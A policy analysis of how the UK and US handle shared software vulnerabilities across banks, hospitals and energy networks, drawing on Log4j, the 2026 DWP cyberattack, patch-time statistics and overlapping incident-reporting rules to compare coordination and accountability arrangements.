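One technology company saw a sharp rise in scanning for Log4j less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second to exploit it, though companies found it hard to distinguish attackers from researchers looking for vulnerable systems. Many defenders first heard about the flaw on Twitter, which was fast, but an engineer at a small hospital who didn't follow the right accounts would have learned about it later.

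The NCSC is the natural body to send the remote-access warning. It needs a contact at each operator who can act at weekends, and it must agree with the supplier what the warning may reveal. The bank's security team can use technical details, but the hospital may need only an instruction to disconnect the scanner from outside networks and the manufacturer's phone number.

Existing relationships save time at this point. In 2021 CISA had just set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group for sharing information with companies. Its members gave CISA 17 analyses of the Log4j threat that CISA would otherwise have seen only days later, when the companies published them. CISA could also use some material that the companies never made public. This is some of the best evidence for a standing exchange, although the board relied partly on accounts from members who had reason to praise the group.

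### Switching systems off

Before the supplier finishes a patch, operators can protect themselves by switching the program off or limiting who can connect to it. The bank might let staff log in only from approved computers. The hospital can keep using its scanner, but if it breaks down, the hospital may have to wait for an engineer to visit. The electricity network can send staff to its substations by road, which is tolerable for a week in June but dangerous during a winter storm.

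Operators and regulators therefore have to agree how long each organisation can manage without the program. An energy company may delay the decision if it fears a penalty for restoring power slowly. The supplier can also waste time by recommending a setting that blocks the attack but stops older versions from working.

The November attack on the DWP gives some idea of what switching services off involves. Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline, including the websites where people manage their state pensions and Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. On the Saturday, the department confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to gain access to its systems.

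The Universal Credit website returned on Wednesday 2 December, nearly six days later, but people making new claims still couldn't verify their identity documents online. About 8.4 million people received the benefit in August, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The department kept making its regular payments throughout the disruption, normally about 2.5 million a day, worth £1.3 billion. An operator that can keep providing its most important service while its website is closed can act early on a warning.

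Officials' claims about AI's role in the attack go beyond the evidence they have shown. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer, he said that the government was confirming it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street used weaker wording that day, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

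The government has not published forensic findings to support these claims, or named the attackers, the tools they used or the agency that assessed AI's role. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used ordinary automated programs for decades. Investigators may have better evidence that they can't yet publish.

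As of early December, the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, though some of the affected systems held personal information and the investigation was continuing. The government had not said how the attackers tried to get in. They may have used a stolen password, a mistake in one system's settings or a flaw that other departments share. Until the method is known, nobody can say whether a faster patch or a cross-sector warning would have helped.

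In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of Illumio praised the department for acting quickly, but said such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". He meant that an organisation has to turn everything off when it can't tell how far an attacker has moved. Illumio has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells products that limit such movement, but the diagnosis fits the hospital in the hypothetical case well. If the hospital had kept the scanner separate from the rest of its network, it could disconnect the scanner alone.

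### How long repair takes

The supplier writes the patch and tests it on the versions customers use. Each operator then tests it on its own systems, finds a time to install it and prepares to reverse the change if something breaks. The operator needs instructions from the supplier and, in some industries, its regulator's agreement before it interrupts service.

Narayan said in October that repair times for "identified weaknesses" had fallen from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is encouraging, but the UK government's original announcement, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, applies those figures only to weaknesses in the Domain Name System, which turns website names into the numbers that computers use to find them. For other weaknesses, the median repair time fell from 53 days to 32. A flaw in a remote-access program would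 belong to this slower group.

All of these times run from the day the monitoring service alerts an organisation to the day the organisation fixes the problem. They leave out any time before the alert. If a working attack appears ten days after the alert, an operator that takes the median time is exposed for the following periods:

| Type of weakness | Median repair time | Days exposed to the attack |
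|---|---|---|
| Domain name system, before the service | 50 days | 40 |
| Domain name system, with the service | 8 days | 0 |
| Other weaknesses, before the service | 53 days | 43 |
| Other weaknesses, with the service | 32 days | 22 |

For domain weaknesses, the improvement cuts the typical organisation's exposure from almost six weeks to none. For a flaw like the one in the remote-access program, it cuts exposure by about half. These results assume that the operator has no temporary protection and that a patch is available on the day of the alert. If the attack appeared the day after the alert, even an eight-day repair would leave seven days of exposure.

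A median also doesn't show how long the slowest organisations took, and an attacker needs only one that is still exposed. The UK government did not publish how many took more than ten days, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that every public body was safe by then.

The service probably helped. It sends an organisation specific instructions and tracks the problem until somebody fixes it, and the backlog of critical domain weaknesses fell by 75%. But the government was measuring its own programme, and other changes in the same period may have contributed to the fall. Fixing many domain weaknesses only requires correcting a record, which is much easier than testing and installing new software on a hospital scanner.

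The quickest repair may not be the final one either. After Apache's first Log4j fix on 10 December 2021, researchers found more flaws, and Apache released more versions on 14, 18 and 28 December. An organisation that had spent the weekend installing the first fix had to start again on Tuesday. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that this contributed to confusion and fatigue, and that work on Log4j delayed the response to other vulnerabilities. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to correct the underlying cause and look for other flaws of the same kind. In the remote-access case, if the supplier spent two extra days looking for every other way around the password, thousands of customers might avoid a second repair.

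### Equipment that can't wait for a patch, or never gets one

The bank could install the patch on its office computers within two days. The hospital may have to wait until the scanner's manufacturer has tested the patch, because a change to the machine's software could affect the images doctors rely on. The electricity network might plan to update its substations during maintenance in three months. If an attack became available on day ten, waiting until day 90 to install the patch would leave those substations exposed for 80 days.

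Until then, they would need a temporary measure. Engineers could put an up-to-date computer between the internet and the old equipment to check every login before passing it on. They could open the connection only for scheduled repairs. If the supplier no longer exists or won't update an old version, the operator may have to keep remote access off permanently or replace the equipment.

Setting a deadline won't give operators the money and engineers these measures need. The taskforce can find out which operators need the same replacement part or specialist and ask the supplier to serve the most dangerous sites first. Regulators should also record temporary measures as unfinished work, with a date for checking that they still work. Otherwise somebody may reopen a closed connection six months later to fix an unrelated fault.

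The board's review of Log4j offers little guidance on medical equipment. The board had only 90 days and said it had not reached every sector, giving medical devices as an example of one whose experience might have differed. It found that attackers exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted, but hospitals can't assume the same is true of their scanners.

### Checking the repair

Installing a patch keeps new attackers out but does not remove one who is already inside, so operators should check their records for suspicious logins from both before and after the warning. In the Log4j case, one company saw somebody using the flaw on 1 December 2021, eight days before it became public. Defenders who searched only from the date of the announcement would have missed this activity. The company thought it was consistent with testing, and the board found no evidence of malicious use before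 disclosure.

The operator also has to confirm that it has updated every copy. For the hospital, this means asking whether any other machine came with the same program. The energy regulator may want test results rather than a statement that the work is done. The NCSC can provide a safe test for all three industries. Staff can lose time if each regulator asks for different evidence.

Operators also have to decide when to reconnect a system. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* explained that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk for customers, so the department brought them back in phases. A taskforce that judged operators by speed alone would give them a reason to skip phased restoration.

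The checks will miss some vulnerable copies, as the board expected with Log4j. CISA's two-week deadline covered civilian federal agencies but not hospitals or banks. In the remote-access case, the taskforce should therefore make a named regulator responsible for any remaining copies before it closes the case, and the NCSC should keep scanning for new ones.

### Reviewing what happened and practising for the next case

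The Log4j board is a useful model for a review across industries. Its members were officials and industry experts, with a chair from the Department of Homeland Security and a deputy chair from Google, and it engaged with nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Its leaders believed that companies cooperated partly because they knew the board could not punish anyone. The board published its findings in July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public.

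It still couldn't establish how much damage attackers had done. It knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, but no organisation had reliable data across industries, and many companies didn't record whether attackers had used that flaw. The quick response may have prevented serious harm, or attackers may have had easier targets. A taskforce would learn more if it asked operators to record the same few details from the first day, such as when they received the warning, when they protected the program and when they finished the repair.

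Review boards need protection from politics as well as access to information. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies. In Britain, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation after the DWP attack and told the department to commission an expert-led review. These should establish more about the attack, but the government has not promised to publish the findings.

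Exercises let officials find some of the same problems before an attack. The DWP told reporters it had "well-rehearsed plans for these scenarios" and had used them immediately, according to London Loves Business' *State pension and Universal Credit portals remain offline*. The uninterrupted payments are consistent with that claim. But the department hasn't said what it rehearsed, and the 2024 assessment of government systems found that response planning was weak across departments.

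A useful exercise for the remote-access case would start with a phone call to the hospital on a Friday evening. The caller would ask whether a particular harmless program was installed on the hospital's systems and time how long a reliable answer took. Officials would then tell the hospital that the supplier's patch had stopped its scanner from working. The electricity network would have to decide how to manage its substations without remote access while a storm approached. If the hospital needed four days to find its copies of the program, buying a better inventory would help more than holding another strategy meeting.

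### Which arrangement saves time at which step

None of the four proposed arrangements speeds up the whole process. In the remote-access case, their main advantages would be as follows:

| Step | Arrangement that helps most | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Standing exchange | The bank already knows whom to tell and on what terms |
| Confirmation | Standing exchange | Members merge duplicates and share tests with the supplier |
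| Finding who is exposed | Central taskforce | One team asks every regulator the same question on the same day |
| Ranking by harm | Sector regulators, with a central taskforce | Regulators judge the consequences and the centre compares industries |
| Warning | Standing exchange for members, central taskforce for others | Contacts and wording are ready in advance |
| Temporary protection | Sector regulators | Operators learn quickly which interruptions their regulator will accept |
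| Repair | Standing exchange for writing the patch, sector regulators for installing it | The supplier gets technical help and operators get a deadline |
| Checking | Sector regulators | They can require evidence that the repair worked |
| Review | Legal duties | Companies have to keep and provide records |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would generally not require the bank to make the first report, because the bank found the flaw before anyone exploited it. If an attacker had already entered the hospital's systems, the bill's 24-hour reporting deadline could bring the case to the NCSC much sooner. The bill may leave out public services such as the DWP's. Ministers plan an amendment that would require a review of whether to include government services, according to IBTimes UK.

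An exchange could warn the hospital a week earlier, but the hospital might not repair its scanner any sooner. The extra week would still help if the hospital used it to disconnect the machine. If nobody at the hospital knew that the scanner contained the program, the earlier warning would protect the bank and the electricity network but leave the hospital as exposed as before.

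## Who decides and who answers when several regulators are responsible

Even if all three operators find their copies of the remote-access program, they may want different things from the supplier. Suppose the bank runs the newest version, which the supplier can repair by Tuesday. The hospital's scanner and the electricity network's substations run an older version, which the supplier will need until the following Monday to repair.

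If the supplier releases the first patch on Tuesday, attackers have six days to use what it reveals against the older version, but waiting until Monday leaves the bank exposed in the meantime.

Each operator has a lawful reason for its position. The bank's supervisors expect it to repair serious flaws quickly. The hospital has to protect its patients, so it must wait for the scanner's manufacturer to test the patch. The electricity network has to maintain supply, which is harder without remote access.

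### Who can overrule whom

In practice the supplier would probably decide, since it controls the patch and its own engineers. It might well favour the customers who pay most for support. That could put the bank first, even though the electricity network has the most dangerous copy.

The regulators' powers are mostly limited to their own industries. The FCA can press the bank and Ofgem can press the electricity network, but neither can tell the other's company to wait. The hospital answers to the health department for cyber security, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for the safety of the scanner, the Care Quality Commission for the quality of treatment, and the Information Commission for patients' records. The NCSC can advise all of these organisations but can't give them orders.

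Ministers have stronger powers, but most cover only one industry. The Electricity Act 1989, for example, lets the energy secretary direct electricity companies in a civil emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations for any industry, but only against a threat of serious damage that existing law can't deal with, and the regulations lapse within 30 days. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they are unlikely to use it to settle a dispute about a patch.

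It is just as hard to say who would answer for bad advice. Suppose a taskforce recommends that an electricity network operator disconnect its substations, and after a storm 20,000 homes wait four hours longer for power because engineers have to drive to each site. Ofgem and the customers would blame the operator first, because it made the decision. The operator would reply that it had followed government advice. The NCSC could say that its advice was general and that operators had to consider their own circumstances. A taskforce without legal powers would probably have no separate legal identity either, so it could not be fined or sued.

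Four problems can arise when responsibility is divided among several regulators. There may be a gap, where no body is responsible for something, or an overlap, where several are. Two bodies may have conflicting purposes, or every body may refuse the blame when something goes wrong. Distinguishing these problems matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, a new regulator might fill a gap but overlap with existing ones.

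### Gaps: the Heathrow fire

In March 2025, a fire at an electricity substation closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day and disrupted the journeys of more than 270,000 passengers. The National Energy System Operator, the public body that plans Britain's energy system, reviewed the incident and reported in July that electricity networks generally did not know which of their customers were critical national infrastructure. There was also no common requirement across industries for such customers to keep operating through a power failure.

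Ofgem supervised the network and the Civil Aviation Authority supervised the airport, but neither regulator was responsible for the connection between the two companies. The remote-access case has a similar gap. Ofgem can require the network to protect its substations, and the health department can require the hospital to protect its scanner, but neither is responsible for checking whether the hospital could cope if an attacker used the flaw to cut off its power.

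### Overlaps: 48 rules on reporting incidents

The best evidence of overlap among regulators is *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a report by the US federal audit office, the Government Accountability Office. It identifies 117 cyber security regulations from 37 federal agencies. Forty-eight of the regulations require private companies to report incidents, and 27 agencies are responsible for those 48. Finance has 15 of these reporting rules, transport 11, health care four and energy two.

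These totals overstate what any one company faces, since a bank isn't subject to all 15 financial rules. GAO called the requirements "potentially" duplicative, and acknowledged that sorting them took judgement and that another team might not get exactly the same results. Its search may also have missed some regulations. GAO didn't measure how many hours companies lost to duplicate reports.

Still, one incident can easily set several clocks running. Take a bank listed on the US stock market. At 9 am on a Monday it establishes that criminals have broken in through the remote-access program. It pays them a ransom at noon on Wednesday, and decides the same day that the incident is important enough to matter to investors. Once a pending national rule takes effect, the bank's deadlines would be roughly as follows:

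| Who receives the report | Time allowed | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours from establishing that a serious incident has happened | Tuesday, 9 pm |
| CISA, about the incident | 72 hours from reasonably believing that it has happened | Thursday, 9 am |
| CISA, about the ransom | 24 hours from payment | Thursday, noon |
| Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days from deciding that the incident matters to them | The following Tuesday |

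MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that the CISA deadlines come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, the new rule would leave existing duties in place. A bank with customers in several states would usually also have to report the theft of their data under state laws.

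Agencies also use different reporting forms. The Department of Homeland Security found in 2023 that the federal government used 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and that only three of 22 agencies accepted another agency's form (Healey, 2026, *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*). Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of the same findings, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Some rules only asked companies to report "promptly".

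Industry representatives told GAO that reporting to several agencies left them less time to deal with the incident itself. They have an interest in lighter regulation, but the complaint is plausible, because the engineer who knows what happened is often the person trying to stop it. Duplicate reports also make it harder to find a shared vulnerability. If a bank describes the remote-access flaw on one form and a hospital describes it differently on another, officials may not realise the two incidents are related.

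Britain has fewer bodies to report to but some of the same overlap. If criminals reached patients' records through the scanner, the hospital might have to tell the health department under the 2018 cyber regulations and the Information Commission under data protection law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add the NCSC to that list.

### What the United States has done about the overlap

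American officials have agreed for years that they should simplify these rules. In the 2023 review, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in force and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). GAO's total of 48 came from a different method, so it doesn't prove that the number has risen, but there is no sign that it has fallen.

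The 2023 review made eight recommendations, including a common definition of a reportable incident. Agencies could adapt the definition to their own industries, according to TechTarget. By May 2026 the department had not reported on its progress. A forum where regulators had informally discussed simpler rules had been inactive since late 2024. Other work stopped in 2025, when the Trump administration began to review the presidential memorandum behind it. That review was still going on in June 2026.

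By law, the Office of the National Cyber Director leads this work. GAO sent it questions in September 2025 and June 2026 but received no answers. The White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026 that promised to streamline regulation, but by July it had not released plans for carrying it out. GAO concluded that the agencies' roles "remain unclear". In this case, naming a lead body was not enough to get the rules simplified.

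Congress intended CIRCIA to give CISA one view of serious attacks across all 16 critical infrastructure industries. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text was not public, so nobody outside the government could check this.

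Wiley's lawyers expect the CIRCIA rule to add a layer of reporting, because Congress did not require agencies to remove any existing rules (Mondaq, *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens As CIRCIA Rules Loom*). They are probably right, unless CISA makes generous use of its power to accept reports that companies have already sent to other agencies.

### Conflicts of purpose

Some differences between rules exist for good reasons. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise reporting will fail until governments decide why they need each report, since the purpose determines the deadline and the questions. HIPAA Journal notes that some rules serve national security or public safety, while others protect consumers, investors or privacy.

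These aims can conflict. If the listed bank tells investors about its break-in before the hospital has a patch, it may draw attackers' attention to the remote-access program. The SEC's rule partly addresses this by letting companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and by letting the US attorney general delay publication if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. But the bank may not know that a hospital uses the same program, so it has no reason to ask for a delay.

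A dispute over 5G mobile networks shows what can happen when two agencies each do their own job. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had licensed radio frequencies for the networks. Shortly before they were due to start in January 2022, the Federal Aviation Administration warned that the signals could interfere with the instruments that measure an aircraft's height. Some airlines cancelled flights. AT&T and Verizon agreed to hold back their signals near certain airports, and airlines later had to modify or replace equipment on many aircraft.

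Neither agency in the 5G dispute could overrule the other, so the immediate solution depended on two phone companies agreeing to wait. GAO had warned in 2021 that the bodies that manage radio frequencies lacked a clear process for settling disagreements. The regulators had known about the issue for years, whereas the three operators in the remote-access case would have days to reach a similar compromise.

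### Blame that nobody accepts

The Heathrow fire also led to an argument over responsibility. The chief executive of National Grid, which owned the substation, said two other substations could have supplied the airport throughout. Heathrow replied that it couldn't change its power supply without safely shutting down and restarting hundreds of critical systems. The official review found that moisture in a piece of equipment most likely caused the fire. National Grid had detected signs of the moisture in 2018 but had not fixed the problem.

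Ofgem opened an investigation into National Grid. The regulator can decide whether the company broke the rules on maintaining its equipment, but not whether an airport should be able to change its power supply more quickly. A regulator's findings may therefore settle only part of the question of who is to blame.

Much the same happened after the CrowdStrike outage. Delta sued CrowdStrike over losses the airline put at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said Delta's outdated IT had slowed its recovery. Both companies could be partly right, since CrowdStrike's faulty update started the outage and Delta took days longer to recover than other big American airlines.

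If a taskforce gives advice in an emergency, it adds another organisation to such disputes. It could reduce the confusion by recording who approved each piece of advice, what they knew when they approved it and which risks they accepted. Someone reviewing the storm could then see whether the taskforce had considered the weather forecast, or whether the electricity network's operator had failed to pass it on.

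### Comparing the remedies

Governments have several ways to deal with these problems, and each gives something up:

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A named lead body for each kind of incident | Gaps | Time, if officials misjudge what kind of incident it is |
| Written agreements between regulators | Overlaps | Certainty, because the agreements usually aren't binding |
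| One reporting form | Overlaps | Details that only some regulators need |
| A ministerial power to direct | Conflicts of purpose | Some of the regulators' independence |
| Protection for firms that follow joint advice | Blame | Some ability to punish careless firms |

Officials often don't know at first what kind of incident they have, which makes it hard to choose a lead body on that basis. A week after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government had not said how the attackers tried to get in. The lead could instead depend on the task. Under Barack Obama's 2016 directive, the FBI led the pursuit of attackers while the Department of Homeland Security led the help for victims. In the remote-access case, the NCSC could lead on warnings and the sector regulators on repairs, whatever the investigators later found.

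However, a department with the lead role may not actually lead. In 2023 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported that the Home Office claimed the lead on ransomware, but that a former home secretary had shown no interest in the subject. The committee wanted the Cabinet Office to take over. In 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended that Britain stop relying on a single lead department to prepare for emergencies that affect the whole system. A fault that spreads through hospitals, payments and electricity could easily become such an emergency.

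Written agreements leave every regulator's powers intact, and regulators can sign them without waiting for Parliament. But separate agreements between each pair of Britain's twelve cyber regulators would require 66 documents (12 × 11 ÷ 2), so a single agreement signed by all twelve would be more practical. Somebody also has to keep it up to date. When GAO examined the 5G regulators' arrangements in 2021, their main agreement dated from 2003. The regulators replaced it in 2022, after the dispute with the airlines.

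CIRCIA relies heavily on information-sharing agreements between agencies. A company can skip the report to CISA if it reports to another federal agency that has such an agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. CISA has proposed to allow this only where the other report contains substantially similar information and is due within a similar time. The exception will help few companies if CISA signs only two or three agreements, or if the other agencies require different information.

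A single form would save companies more work. The SC Media opinion article *One report, many missions* proposes that companies send one complete report to CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies. The report would keep its legal protections when forwarded, and each agency could still ask for more information. Collecting reports in one place would make it much easier to notice that a bank and a hospital had the same flaw, but it would also concentrate a great deal of sensitive information there. Every agency would depend on CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, to forward urgent reports on time.

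The form CISA introduced on 9 November 2026 asks for more detail than the old one and uses standard terms for attackers' methods. This helps CISA connect incidents that look unrelated, but victims need longer to complete the form. One compromise would be a short first notice for everybody, giving the affected program, its version and a phone number, followed by separate questions from each regulator after the emergency.

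A ministerial power to direct would settle the dispute between the bank, the hospital and the electricity network fastest. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains such a power, but it would help only if the flaw threatened national security. A minister would also have to choose between risks that specialists find hard to compare, perhaps in a hurry and while journalists were asking about cancelled operations. Regulators are independent partly to protect decisions from that pressure. The power would weaken their independence less if ministers had to consult them and publish reasons afterwards, and if each direction expired within days.

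Operators would act faster on joint advice if they were protected for following it. Ofgem could promise not to penalise the electricity network for longer power cuts if it had disconnected its substations on the taskforce's advice. The Department for Work and Pensions has similarly protected benefit claimants, who will not face sanctions if the attack kept them from an appointment, according to IBTimes UK.

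A firm could misuse the advice to excuse its own neglect. If the network had never trained enough engineers to run its substations by hand, it should still answer for that. The protection should therefore cover only the decision to disconnect, and should end when the taskforce withdraws its advice. A regulator can waive only its own penalties, so a customer whose frozen food spoiled might still claim against the network unless Parliament changed the law.

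### Should a cyber agency also enforce the rules?

Fear of punishment keeps companies quiet about flaws, and it also affects what they disclose when they need help with an intrusion. If the agency that helps a company can also punish it, the company may report only what the law requires and leave out an embarrassing detail that would have helped the next victim, such as that it had ignored an earlier warning about the same program.

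CISA is about to test this concern. It has built its relationships with companies largely on voluntary cooperation, although it can already issue subpoenas in limited cases. Under CIRCIA it could demand information from companies that fail to report, and the government could take them to court. Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the security firm CyberSheath, expects this to turn CISA into a "meaningful enforcement authority", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The article also gives an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. Many of them have probably never dealt with CISA, so it has little trust to lose with them. The risk of losing trust is greater with the large companies that already share information freely.

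People who favour enforcement reply that companies ignore advice when ignoring it has no consequences. Before ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration relied mainly on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. Within three weeks of the attack, the agency issued a directive requiring pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. GAO's list shows that a version of that directive was still in force in 2026.

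A panel that GAO held with industry representatives in 2025 gives both sides some support. GAO reported that participants thought CISA had built trust through voluntary sharing, and that regulations had led companies to invest more in cyber security. These are opinions from a small group, but it is telling that regulated companies gave regulation credit for this. Trust seems to matter most for getting companies to share information early and candidly, while enforcement seems to matter most for getting them to make expensive repairs.

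Britain keeps the two jobs in separate organisations, and under the bill only the regulators could impose fines. But the 24-hour notice would go to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time, so a company could no longer speak to the NCSC about a serious incident before its regulator knew.

A 2023 agreement between the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests how to limit the damage. The NCSC agreed not to pass on what an organisation told it in confidence without first getting the organisation's consent. The ICO agreed to consider reducing fines for organisations that reported incidents to the NCSC and cooperated with it. A taskforce could apply the same confidentiality rule to every industry. The basic facts would go to the regulator and the NCSC, and anything more that a company volunteered would stay with the NCSC unless the company agreed to share it.

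This rule would sometimes leave a regulator unaware of serious negligence. The NCSC would also face an awkward choice if a company told it in confidence about a danger to the public and then refused to act. The rule therefore needs an exception for immediate threats to life, and companies need to know about it before they report anything.

### Holding a partly secret taskforce to account

A taskforce can't publish a list of unpatched flaws, so outsiders would have to judge most of its decisions later. In Britain it isn't clear who would do this. The NCSC is part of GCHQ. The foreign secretary is responsible for GCHQ, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees its secret work. AISI is in the Cabinet Office. A minister told Parliament that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and other national security partners, so part of its work is secret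 too. Other committees question the departments and the financial regulators. If a mistake involved all of these bodies, each committee might learn only part of what happened.

Secrecy could also spread from one member to the others. Freedom of information law exempts GCHQ and information that other public bodies receive from it. If the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, wrote most of the taskforce's papers, journalists and researchers could not obtain those papers from the Cabinet Office either.

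The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, so it is the natural body to examine the taskforce's most sensitive decisions. But the Prime Minister can have passages removed from its reports if they would harm the intelligence agencies' work. In May 2025 the committee warned that it might have to close for lack of money. It also objected to depending on the Cabinet Office for staff, since it oversees parts of that department. Burnham's reorganisation strengthens this objection, because the Cabinet Office now also houses AISI.

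Ministers can be open when they choose to be. AISI wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026 about the risk that AI could outpace human control, and the government published the letter almost at once, as Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports. According to LBC, Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. MPs could therefore question him about the advice he had received. They had much less information when he linked the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to AI tools, because the government had published none of its evidence.

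The outside experts who review the attack may well be honest, but the department will presumably choose them and set their questions. An organisation that might be at fault should not control the review of its own conduct, and neither should a taskforce whose advice contributed to an outage.

The National Audit Office could check how well a taskforce works without publishing its secrets, since it already audits the intelligence agencies' accounts. The taskforce could give the auditors a record of every decision and publish a few totals each quarter: how many flaws it received, how long it took to warn operators, how many repairs were overdue and how often it advised someone to switch off a service. As with Gold Eagle, these totals would be of little use to an attacker, but Parliament could use them to see whether the taskforce was falling behind. An audit works only if officials cooperate,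 as GAO found with the National Cyber Director's office, so the taskforce's written terms should require it to answer auditors' questions.

Companies may hesitate to report flaws to the taskforce because GCHQ, like American intelligence agencies, keeps some flaws secret to use for spying. GCHQ published an outline of how it makes these decisions in 2018, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. A bank that reported the remote-access flaw would want to know whether its report could enter that process while a hospital remained exposed. The government could promise to tell the supplier about every flaw reported to the taskforce. British intelligence would occasionally lose a flaw it could have used, but companies would have one less reason to keep flaws to themselves.
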